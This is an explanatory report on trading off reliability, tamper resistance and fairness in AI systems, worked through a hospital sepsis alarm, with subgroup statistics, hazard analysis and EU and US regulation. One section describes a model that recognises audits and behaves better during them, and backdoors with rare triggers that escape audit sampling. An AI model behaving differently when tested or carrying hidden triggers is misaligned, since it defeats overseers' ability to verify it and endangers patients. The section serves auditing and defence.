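| Women under 65 | 22 of 100: 22% (12–36%) | 30 of 100: 30% (19–45%) | 52 of 100: 52% (38–66%) | 25 of 100: 25% (15–39%) |
| All tested | 19% | 24% | 39% | 17% |

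With 16 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value would be about 56% if the cells were independent. Each cell in the table therefore has a 99.7% interval, based on dividing the permitted 5% error by 16, which keeps the chance of any miss to about 5%. For women under 65 on clean records, this widens the interval from 15–31% to 12–36%.

Suppose the hospital had decided in advance to accept a miss rate of at most 30% on clean records. The alarm passes for three groups because the whole interval for each is below 30%. It does not pass for women under 65, although their observed rate is only 22%, because 100 patients are too few to tell whether the true rate is within the limit. If the observed rate stayed at 22%, about 290 patients would be enough.

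The hospital should report the worst cell prominently, along with the averages. In this case, the alarm missed 52% of septic women under 65 when it was under attack. But small groups produce extreme results by chance, so the worst of 16 cells will often look worse than it is. The hospital should therefore retest that group on new patients. The intervals in the attacked column cover only the uncertainty from the choice of patients, and a better attack could raise every figure in that column.

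Abstention reduced missed cases from 19% to 17% overall but increased them from 22% to 25% among women under 65. That increase is only three patients, so it is a reason to collect more data rather than evidence of harm.

The hospital needs a second table for false alarms among patients without sepsis, because an alarm that sounded for everyone would miss no cases. Neither table covers poisoned training data, corrupted updates or stolen passwords. Evidence on those belongs in the wider assurance case, and monitoring has to continue after release.

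### Missing labels and overlapping groups

Hospitals often don't know which group a patient belongs to, and the law may limit what they can ask. Suppose the alarm missed 20 of 100 septic patients recorded as members of a group, and 10 of another 30 whose group is unknown. If those 10 missed patients all belong to the group and the other 20 do not, the group's miss rate is 30 of 110, or 27%. If only the other 20 belong to it, the rate is 20 of 120, or 17%. Reporting both figures is more honest than leaving out the unknown patients, who may differ from the rest.

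A hospital could instead infer each patient's group, perhaps from a name or address, but mistakes tend to make disparities look smaller. If one in five people in each of two inferred groups belongs to the other, a true gap of 10 percentage points will look like 6, provided the mistakes are unrelated to whether the alarm works.

Testing overlapping groups requires many more patients. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in each of the 180 combinations of sex, age, race and insurance in the Boston X-ray data would take about 44,000 septic patients, even if the hospital could recruit the same number for each combination. With four conditions, there would be 720 combinations, and correcting for that many comparisons would roughly quadruple the number of patients needed.

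A hospital is unlikely to manage that, but it can choose a few combinations to test in advance, based on medical reasons or earlier failures. It can also search half of its data for groups that the alarm works badly for, then check them on the other half. Statistical models that pool information across similar groups give steadier estimates, but they pull the estimates for small groups towards the average, which can hide the unusual group an auditor is looking for.

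### Systems that behave differently when audited

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen violated that assumption with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced a car's pollution only during the test. The supplier of a medical model could do something similar, and a model trained to do well on tests might learn to recognise them without anyone intending it.

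Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by drawing cases from live use without warning. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same record, they can also resubmit live records in an audit and compare the new answers with the originals. If at least 1% of answers differ, checking 300 randomly chosen records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one difference.

A backdoor that responds to a rare trigger is much harder to find this way. If the trigger appears in one record in a million, an auditor would need about three million records for the same chance of including it. If an attacker adds the trigger only after the audit, testing more records beforehand would not reveal it. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the hospital is running the same model file that the auditor tested, but it cannot show that the file was free of backdoors.

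## How do engineers balance the three in one system?

Engineers can balance the three properties by analysing accidents, attacks and unequal harms together, setting a minimum standard for each property before testing, and repeating every test when the system changes. The methods for analysing unequal harms are newer than the mature methods for accidents and attacks, and largely separate from them.

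### Accidents, attacks and unequal harms

Suppose a hospital wants its sepsis alarm to take oxygen readings directly from networked bedside monitors instead of waiting for nurses to enter them. Faster data should mean earlier alarms, but the change could also make the system easier to tamper with, less reliable and less fair.

| List | How the monitor connection could cause harm |
|---|---|
| Accidents | A clip slips off a finger, and the alarm treats the last good reading as current |
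| Attacks | An intruder replaces a sick patient's reading with a normal one |
| Unequal harms | Oximeters read higher on dark skin, so the alarm overlooks low oxygen more often in these patients |

A safety engineer working alone might discard any reading that differs by more than 4 points from a blood test taken at the same time. This would catch some loose clips and some crude tampering. But suppose readings are correct on average for light skin and 1 point too high for dark skin, with the same random error (a standard deviation of 2 points). The check would then discard 4.6% of genuine readings from patients with light skin and 7.3% from patients with dark skin. An engineer who had all three lists might prefer a better sensor and a connection that authenticates the monitor.

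System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, is a systematic way to draw up such lists. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. For the sepsis alarm, the steps are:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The alarm prompts a nurse, the nurse calls a doctor, the doctor orders treatment, and the results return to the alarm through the patient's record.
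3. Find the ways each action could be unsafe, for example because it is missing, mistaken or late.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

The security extension, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate causes to the last step. A frozen reading and a falsified one can both lead to a missing alarm, so engineers can look for a control that prevents both. However, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that three of the available STPA tools cover device failures but not malicious attacks.

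Fairness can enter at the first step only if someone lists unequal treatment as a loss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI and applied it to a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies. The losses they listed were death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of privacy. They did not list unequal detection, although their list for an image generator included loss of diversity and accessibility. If a hospital added "sepsis goes undetected more often in one group than in another", an oximeter that worked as designed could still be a source of hazard.

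*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate analysis for unfairness, based on an older safety method. Analysts map a process, look for possible unfairness at each step, rate its impact and likelihood, and change the process to reduce it. They rate the impact of intentional, justified differences as "none", which could include a sepsis alarm's use of age. The researchers applied the method to recruitment at an engineering company and a public higher-education institution, and found hazards in up to 27% of process elements. Staff considered the hazards relevant and most of the proposed remedies appropriate. But the researchers collected opinions and did not measure whether hiring became fairer, and recruitment is very different from an automated alarm.

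Combining the three lists into one risk score is difficult. Medical-device engineers normally define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its 2026 cybersecurity guidance that engineers cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. It recommends instead assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness. An average probability can also hide a fault that affects only a small group.

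Analysts can also start from known conflicts. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions between properties such as accuracy, fairness, robustness and privacy. Some depend on circumstances. Training a model to resist attacks, for example, may improve its accuracy when data are scarce and reduce it when data are plentiful. The paper also states that fairness measures never improve accuracy. That may be true of a fairness constraint applied to a fixed dataset, but better data improved both fairness and accuracy in most of the US property tax systems where the better data made a significant difference.

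### Gaps in the engineering standards

Carmakers divide the work among several standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough. *PCICF* (2025) gives the example of a detector that ignores a skateboarder because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) points out. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers those, and it refers to ISO 26262 so that safety and security teams can align their early design work.

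According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the newer ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts. *PCICF* notes that ISO/PAS 8800 mentions diversity of size, age and pose in training and test data. Such diversity could help lower pedestrian detectors' higher miss rate for children. But requiring diverse data does not limit how much more often a detector may miss children than adults.

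Medical standards come closer to combining the three properties. The FDA recommends assessing safety and security separately and checking that a control for one kind of risk does not create another, as when an access lock delays emergency treatment. ISO/TS 24971-2 (2026) applies the usual risk process for medical devices to machine learning, and covers unwanted bias and information security. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI.

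NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the companion document's table of hazards but notes that the document rarely explains how to measure the risks it names. Manufacturers still have to decide how many patients to test in each group and how large a difference between groups to accept.

### Minimums or a weighted score

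A list of hazards does not settle how much of one property to give up for another. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, compare five approaches. The simplest is to let one property dominate, which takes little effort but rules out compromise. Another is to score each design on every property and add the scores:

total = w₁ × reliability + w₂ × fairness + w₃ × tamper resistance,

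where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. This makes the priorities explicit, but people may disagree about the weights. A high score on one property can also hide a dangerously low score on another.

A hospital can prevent this by setting fixed minimums. It rejects every model that falls below any of them, then chooses the remaining model that does best on the property it most wants to improve. The figures below, which are invented, show the share of septic patients that each of three candidate models detects at the same false positive rate.

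| | Minimum | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All septic patients | 75% | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| Worst-served group | 70% | 62% | 74% | 72% |
| All septic patients, under attack | 55% | 72% | 58% | 65% |
| Equally weighted score | None | 72.7 | 71.3 | 71.7 |

Model A has the best overall detection rate and the best weighted score, but it fails the minimum for the worst-served group. If the hospital wants the highest overall detection rate among the models that pass, it should choose B, even though B has the lowest weighted score. Doubling the weight on fairness would also put B first, with 72.0 points against 71.8 for C and 70.0 for A, so the choice of weights can affect which patients benefit.

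Meeting the minimum also means detecting fewer cases overall. If the worst-served group makes up 100 of every 1,000 septic patients, B detects 12 more of them than A but 32 fewer of the other 900. B is also easier to attack. A hospital should know these numbers before it decides that 70% is the right minimum. Setting a minimum detection rate is still safer than limiting the gap between groups, because a developer could narrow the gap by detecting fewer cases in the better-served groups.

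Model B scores 74% for the worst-served group, only 4 points above the 70% minimum. The hospital would need to test about 460 patients in that group for the 95% confidence interval around that score to stay above 70%.

ISO's final draft recommends setting acceptance criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence them. A hospital that had already seen A's results might be tempted to lower the minimum to 60%. If no candidate passes, the hospital can look for better data, limit the alarm to patients for whom it works well, or keep its existing procedure.

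Sanderson and colleagues also describe six conditions from medical ethics for overriding one principle in favour of another. Two are especially useful here. No morally better alternative should exist, and the override should go no further than necessary. Before accepting B's weaknesses, the hospital should therefore check whether a better oximeter would improve detection without the same sacrifice.

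### Building safeguards around the model

**Independent monitors.** An engineer who cannot verify a complex model may be able to verify a simpler program that monitors it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI component against formal rules, records the results and moves the system to a safe state if it detects a failure. A car might slow down and stop. A sepsis alarm cannot safely go silent, so it should clearly warn that it is off, and nurses should return to regular checks.

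A monitor that rejects unusual records, like a model that abstains, may do so most often for the kinds of patients who were rare in the training data. An attacker could also trigger rejections on purpose.

Two redundant models can catch cases that one would miss, provided they make different errors. Suppose each model misses 20% of septic patients in the majority group and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. If their errors are independent and staff respond when either model raises an alarm, the pair misses only 4% of the majority group's cases, but the false alarm rate rises to 19%.

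Now suppose both models were trained on the same few records of minority patients and miss the same 30% of their cases. The second model does not help these patients, and the gap in miss rates between them and other patients grows from 10 percentage points to 26. Redundancy has made the alarm more reliable on average but less equal across groups. Its effect on security is mixed, because an attacker who wants to suppress a patient's alarm has to fool both models, but one who wants to overwhelm staff with false alarms has to fool only one.

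**Fallbacks.** If the model fails, a simpler scoring system or a scheduled nurse's check can take over. Designers must also decide whether access controls should allow or block access when they fail. The hospital should test the fallback on every patient group, because patients the model often can't handle will depend on it most. The hospital also needs enough staff to run the fallback when the model fails for everyone.

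**Signed updates.** A system that refuses updates without the supplier's cryptographic signature keeps out altered files, but not signed updates that are unsafe or unfair. It may also stop a hospital from correcting a threshold that works badly for its own patients. The supplier could allow changes to the threshold within a tested range and require a second authorised person to approve them.

A log of inputs, scores, model versions and staff responses can help investigators find both attacks and ordinary failures. To find failures that affect some groups more than others, they also need to know each patient's group. Cresswell notes that collecting this information exposes people to greater harm if it leaks. The hospital can store group data separately, restrict access and delete records it no longer needs, but deleting them too early could hide a slow decline in one group's care.

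### The case for using the alarm

Engineers bring the evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The main claim might be that the alarm is acceptable for adults on the hospital's general wards. Supporting claims would cover its detection rate, false alarms, performance in each group and resistance to plausible attacks. Each claim needs evidence, such as the joint test table, and a list of the assumptions that could make it false if they are wrong.

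A fairness claim in the case has to name the groups, the criterion and the minimum. A reviewer can test the claim that "the alarm detects at least 70% of septic patients in each listed group", whereas "the model is unbiased" is too vague to test. The case should also cover the safeguards, for example by showing that the monitor does not send one group to a worse fallback more often than others.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a detailed safety case for an automatic pedestrian braking system. The safety case leaves out security because it follows ISO 21448, so its conclusion does not cover every danger to pedestrians.

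Leveson, who helped develop STPA, has also criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A team that wants to show its alarm is fair might report equal AUCs for men and women without checking the miss rates. Every statement in its safety case could be true even if the alarm missed more cases among women and they received worse care as a result.

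One remedy is to have people outside the development team look for reasons to reject the alarm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests using STPA's loss scenarios to test whether a safety case covers enough. For example, a reviewer would find a gap if no part of the case addressed a scenario involving a falsified oxygen reading. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, in which developers record doubts and counterarguments alongside the supporting evidence. These methods make selective evidence easier to notice, but they depend on reviewers who have enough time and the authority to stop a release.

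Publishing the whole case would let more people check it, but Sanderson, Douglas and Lu warn that details of a model and its training can help attackers. They suggest giving fuller access to trusted parties, which could include an independent auditor.

### Changing the alarm after release

The FDA lists secure and timely updates among its security objectives for medical devices. But an update can introduce new errors, and testing it properly may take much longer than writing it. If a hospital treats 250 septic patients a month, 25 of them from the worst-served group, collecting 460 new test cases from that group would take about a year and a half. That is far too long to leave open a flaw that lets intruders silence the alarm.

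How much testing the patch needs first depends on what it changes. If it changes only the network software, engineers can run stored patient records through the old and new versions and check that the scores match and arrive on time. This might take hours, and most of the earlier evidence about the model would still apply. If the patch retrains the model, the scores no longer have to match, and the hospital needs to repeat the tests of reliability, fairness and attack resistance. Stored records can provide early results, but developers who reuse them many times may tune the model to those particular patients.

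While testing continues, the hospital can, for example, disconnect the vulnerable monitors and have nurses enter readings by hand. This reduces the risk of attack but may delay alarms. The hospital can also install the patch on a few wards first and keep the old version ready, as long as returning to it would not reopen a dangerous flaw.

Cresswell uses a fictional bank, SiloBank, to show how retraining a model to fix one problem can invalidate an earlier approval. The bank builds a model to decide credit card applications. Its compliance team finds the model fair, and another team approves its robustness and explanations. The privacy team then asks for better protection against information leaks, so the developers retrain the model. The privacy team approves the new version, and the bank releases it without repeating the fairness test.

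Months later, a married couple with shared finances apply for the same card, and the bank approves only one of them. Other financially secure women report rejections too. An internal audit finds that the model heavily disadvantages women. The compliance team had done its job, but the model it approved was not the one the bank released.

The privacy method was differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), which limits how much any one person's record can affect training. It shrinks each large training signal g to a maximum size C:

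clipped g = g × min(1, C / size of g).

Differentially private training limits the size of each record's signal to a maximum, C, and then adds random noise. Suppose a typical majority record has a signal of size 1, and a minority record that the model predicts badly has a signal of size 4. Ordinary training gives the minority record four times as much influence, which helps the model correct its error. With C set to 1, both records have the same influence, so protecting individuals' privacy weakens the correction that the minority needs.

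The bank is invented, but researchers have observed this effect in real models. Cresswell reviews ten pairs of properties, including privacy and explainability, and finds examples for each pair where improving one property harmed the other, and vice versa. Because Cresswell deliberately looked for negative effects, the review shows that they are possible in many places, not how often they occur.

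Cresswell recommends ranking the properties with developers, users and affected people before building a model, and writing automated tests for as many as possible. Whenever developers fix a problem with one property, they should measure the effect on all the others. They should manage the most serious interactions according to the agreed priorities, without expecting to improve everything at once. This is Cresswell's answer to critics who could object that the approach is impractical or makes models less useful. Automated tests make the measurements much easier to repeat, but they cannot replace data from new patients when the stored records are out of date.

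### Monitoring and retirement

The alarm's performance can change even if nobody updates it, because patients, equipment and treatment change. According to NSF, manufacturers following ISO/TS 24971-2 should plan for this when performance after release affects safety. The plan should define how often to check for drift, what triggers retraining and when to return to an earlier version. It should also track versions of the device, model, training data and test data, so that an investigator can tell which model missed a patient.

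Monitoring only the average would detect a general failure much sooner than a failure in one group. Suppose the miss rate rises from 20% to 30%. A simple test with a 5% chance of a false warning and an 80% chance of detecting the rise needs about 110 septic patients. The hospital treats that many in about two weeks, but would need more than four months to treat as many from the worst-served group. Checking each group every week would not solve this, because repeated tests of small samples produce many false warnings unless the analyst corrects for them.

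Engineers can get a faster warning from measures that do not require a final diagnosis, such as missing oxygen readings, alarm rates or the share of cases that reach the fallback. A sudden change in one group is a reason to investigate, but the cause could be an attack, a broken sensor or a real change in the patients.

The hospital should retire the alarm if it falls below a minimum and nobody can repair it, or if the supplier stops fixing security flaws and no other protection is adequate. Retiring the alarm could also lead to accidents, attacks and unequal harms, so those risks need their own analysis. Staff must know when to stop relying on the alarm, and engineers must remove its network access and protect the patient data it leaves behind. The replacement procedure has to work for the patients the alarm served well, including those whom doctors overlooked before the hospital installed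 it.

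## What do regulators require, and who settles the trade-off?

Regulators in Europe and the United States address tamper resistance, reliability and fairness, but they seldom specify how well a system must do on each or which should take priority when they conflict. A hospital that sets a minimum for each property, as in the choice between models A, B and C, therefore mostly has to choose the numbers itself.

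| | EU AI Act | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | System should be valid and reliable |
| Tamper resistance | Protection against poisoning and altered inputs | Security plan and patches for connected devices | System should be secure and resilient |
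| Fairness | Checks for bias in the data | Draft guidance recommends results by subgroup | System should be fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Conflicts | Provider must seek an appropriate balance | Benefits weighed against risks for each device | Depends on context and values |
| Legal force | Binding, but not yet for high-risk systems | Statutes bind, guidance does not | Voluntary |

### The EU AI Act

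The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as credit scoring or emergency triage, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set these duties to start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

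An AI product already on sale by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, in which case all of them apply. This spares suppliers from recertifying products that work, but it gives the supplier of an older sepsis alarm a reason not to retrain it for a group of patients it serves badly.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The attacks it covers include poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead a model. Under Article 10, providers must use representative data and look for and reduce biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Neither article limits the difference in error rates between groups. A developer could train an alarm on a representative set of patients and still miss more cases among those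 with dark skin, because oximeters misread their oxygen levels.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, comes closest to a rule on trade-offs. It requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to achieve "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements", but it does not specify how to resolve conflicts between them.

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, according to the copy published by the consultancy DATUREX. They must also consider likely harm to under-18s and other vulnerable groups. Providers therefore have to decide what counts as a pass before they see the results, but they choose the threshold themselves. Article 9 does not specify, for example, whether an alarm should detect at least 60% or 70% of cases in the worst-served group.

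The Act also covers failures after release. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights as well as a death, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider might therefore have to report an alarm that unlawfully discriminated, even if nobody could link it to a patient's injury.

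Other laws can partly replace these requirements. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply. Medical device law has detailed rules on safety, so equivalence may be easier to show for safety than for bias. A system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This will not help most hospital suppliers, because that Act excludes medical devices.

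### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider cannot compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The amendment's new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The provider restricts reuse, applies strong security and limits access to authorised people.
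- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

Hospitals that deploy a high-risk system, and companies with other AI systems, may use sensitive data on similar terms, but Article 4a does not require them to look for bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict test, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored it.

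The conditions protect patients against leaks but make some fairness tests harder. Hospitals with few minority patients would benefit from pooling records. The ban on sharing seems to prevent this, although the hospitals could still combine anonymous totals. Deleting the data after correcting a bias also makes it harder to see whether the bias returns, and the provider may have to collect the data again to check.

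### Standards that could supply the numbers

Harmonised standards are technical documents that turn the Act's general wording into procedures and tests. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, and does not specify how many cases the company's model may miss.

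Standards on accuracy, bias and cybersecurity could matter more, because their drafters may have to decide questions that lawmakers left open. Standards bodies rely heavily on industry experts, and patients seldom have the time or money to take part. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in drafting standards, which would let outsiders see how a committee reached a number but would not give them a vote on it.

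### FDA rules for medical devices

US device law is firmest on security. Since 2023, manufacturers of connected devices have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide patches and list each device's software components. The law has no equivalent requirement that a device work comparably well for different groups, and that expectation appears mainly in guidance.

| Subject | Status |
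|---|---|
| Security of connected devices | Law in force since 2023, with final guidance |
| Pre-approved change plans for AI | Authorised by law in 2022, with final guidance |
| AI-enabled device software | Draft guidance from January 2025 |
| Pulse oximeters | Draft guidance from January 2025 |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper from August 2026 |

The draft on AI-enabled software comes closest to covering all three properties together. It recommends that manufacturers report performance by subgroup and discusses threats such as data poisoning. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising this draft is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final oximeter guidance is in the second tier, which the FDA will publish if resources permit.

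The FDA's draft oximeter guidance recommends testing at least 150 people across a range of skin tones. The 2013 guidance recommended at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. The 2013 recommendation remains the formal one until the FDA finalises the draft.

A pre-approved change plan lets a manufacturer update a device without a new application. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them.

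The tests in the plan settle future trade-offs before anyone knows what those trade-offs will be. Suppose a plan allows any retrained sepsis alarm that detects at least 80% of cases overall. An update raises detection from 80.7% to 84.4% for nine-tenths of septic patients but lowers it from 74% to 60% for the rest. The update passes because the overall rate rises from 80% to 82%. It would have failed if the plan had required at least 70% detection in each group.

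### Generative AI devices

The FDA has not yet issued guidance on medical devices that use generative AI, but it is gathering views to inform future guidance, according to MedTech Dive. Its early discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invited comments until 19 October 2026. The paper proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

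The paper classifies each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels of independence. A sepsis system could operate at any of these levels.

| Level | Possible sepsis system |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Shows a nurse the patient's estimated risk |
| Action-directing | Tells the nurse to call a doctor now |
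| Action-taking under supervision | Orders a blood test, subject to a doctor's approval |
| Fully autonomous | Orders tests and treatment itself |

A system's independence affects security as well as reliability. An intruder who falsifies a risk estimate still has to mislead a doctor, but one who controls an autonomous system can order treatment directly. Neither axis measures how easy the attack is or which patients are harmed by errors. Two systems could have the same position on both axes even if one missed twice as many cases among Black patients, so reviewers would need separate evidence on ease of attack and on how errors differ between groups of patients.

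The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that devices with open-ended inputs and changing models are hard to evaluate fully in advance. The monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sample cases.

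That exchange would be riskier for small groups. In the earlier monitoring example, a hospital needed about two weeks to detect a rise in missed cases across all patients, but more than four months in the worst-served group. The patients with the least evidence before approval would also wait longest for monitoring to reveal a problem. Pooling results from many hospitals would shorten the wait if the hospitals recorded the groups in the same way.

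In comments on a separate FDA request, hospitals and medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring because many hospitals lack the resources, MedTech Dive reports. But neither can monitor alone, because a manufacturer can combine data from many sites while only the hospital knows what happened to its patients.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA is considering whether a device is riskier when patients use it without a clinician, because they may be less able to spot a bad answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to any presumption that such use is riskier. The Chamber argues that a tool offering information for a patient's next appointment differs greatly from one recommending an immediate change of medication.

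The Chamber is right that what happens between the output and the treatment matters. But a patient with no clinician to consult may act on either kind of answer, and people with poor access to care are probably more likely to be in that position. Both points are reasons to rate a device by the checks its actual users will have.

The Chamber also wants objective criteria for placing a device on each axis, with worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of reducing the risk. It asks the FDA to count both the harm from sending people to hospital needlessly and the harm from failing to send people who need to go, a point the FDA had already raised. Weighing these two harms is part of choosing the operating point.

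Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each position on the axes would require, or which functions count as medical devices. Software that does not count as a medical device is not subject to these FDA requirements, so more of the decision is left to the hospital that buys it.

### Discrimination law in the United States

US hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applied this to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include a sepsis alarm. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

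The rule does not ban those inputs, so an alarm can still use age where it improves detection. However, an alarm that leaves out race but relies on oximeter readings may serve Black patients worse without appearing on the hospital's list of tools the rule requires it to identify. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but it only helps if somebody notices the problem.

Enforcement has become less certain. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Most of the unequal errors described so far are of this kind. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but its decision did not concern clinical tools. An executive order cannot repeal Section 1557, though courts have disagreed about whether patients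 can use it to sue over unintended disparities.

### NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is the most explicit of these documents about trade-offs. It says that organisations can use measurements to identify a conflict and its size, but not to determine how to resolve it. The right resolution depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, and the organisation should make its decision openly and be able to justify it. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk.

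This advice is sensible, but the framework is voluntary, so suppliers don't have to follow it. A supplier could also follow it by recording that it accepted worse detection in a small group of patients to improve security, even if those patients would have objected. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Such a revision could make organisations less likely to check for errors that affect some groups more than others, though the mathematical conflicts between the properties would remain.

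### Who decides in practice

The manufacturer usually makes the most important choices, because it selects the training data, the defences against attack and the tests. A hospital can reject the product, but it generally cannot undo a training method that protected the average patient but left a minority worse off.

Hospitals have more control over the operating point. Epic's alarm needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so a manufacturer could not sensibly have set one threshold for both. A hospital also decides how many nurses respond to alarms and what happens when the system fails. Many small hospitals lack the patients and statisticians to test these choices for each group, and may accept the supplier's default.

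Regulators mostly judge whether a manufacturer's evidence supports the product's stated use. They can refuse a product or ask for more tests, but they seldom compare it with a fairer or more secure version that the manufacturer chose not to build.

Courts act after harm has occurred and tend to examine how an organisation made its decision. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by using face recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased or say what difference in error rates would be acceptable. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation for defective software. The directive does not cover discrimination that causes no injury or other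 listed damage.

Patients have the least influence, although they suffer the consequences of errors. They can complain to a regulator or answer a consultation, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that some sent the FDA comments on generative AI. But a patient whose condition an alarm missed may never learn that the hospital used one. Even one who finds out cannot tell from a single case whether the alarm performs badly for a whole group.

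### Context or fixed minimums?

Regulators have good reasons to let the balance between misses and false alarms vary with context. The balance that suits a hospital may be wrong for a criminal court. Patients and equipment differ between hospitals, and a numerical requirement that is demanding today may be too easy to meet in five years. A badly chosen rule can also do harm. For example, a supplier could comply with a law requiring equal detection rates by detecting fewer cases in the better-served group.

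The case for legal minimums starts with incentives, because the manufacturer and the hospital choose the balance while other people suffer the consequences, and a small group has little influence as customers. A supplier that spends money on better detection for 2% of patients may lose sales to a cheaper rival with the same average performance. A minimum for both suppliers removes the advantage of skipping that work. It also gives a court or regulator something definite to check, whereas almost any choice can pass as "an appropriate balance" if the supplier documents it well.

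A fixed numerical limit protects people only if it applies to the right measure. The oximeter standard limits root mean square error, which may even have made it harder to notice that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in some groups than in others, because a device that met the limit appeared accurate.

A legal minimum also has to specify what evidence would show that a system meets it. Suppose the law required an alarm to detect 70% of septic patients in every group, and each hospital checked this on 50 patients. An alarm with a true detection rate of 74% would fail the check about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 66% would pass about one time in three. The manufacturer would need to pool results from many hospitals, and the law would have to specify how much uncertainty it allowed.

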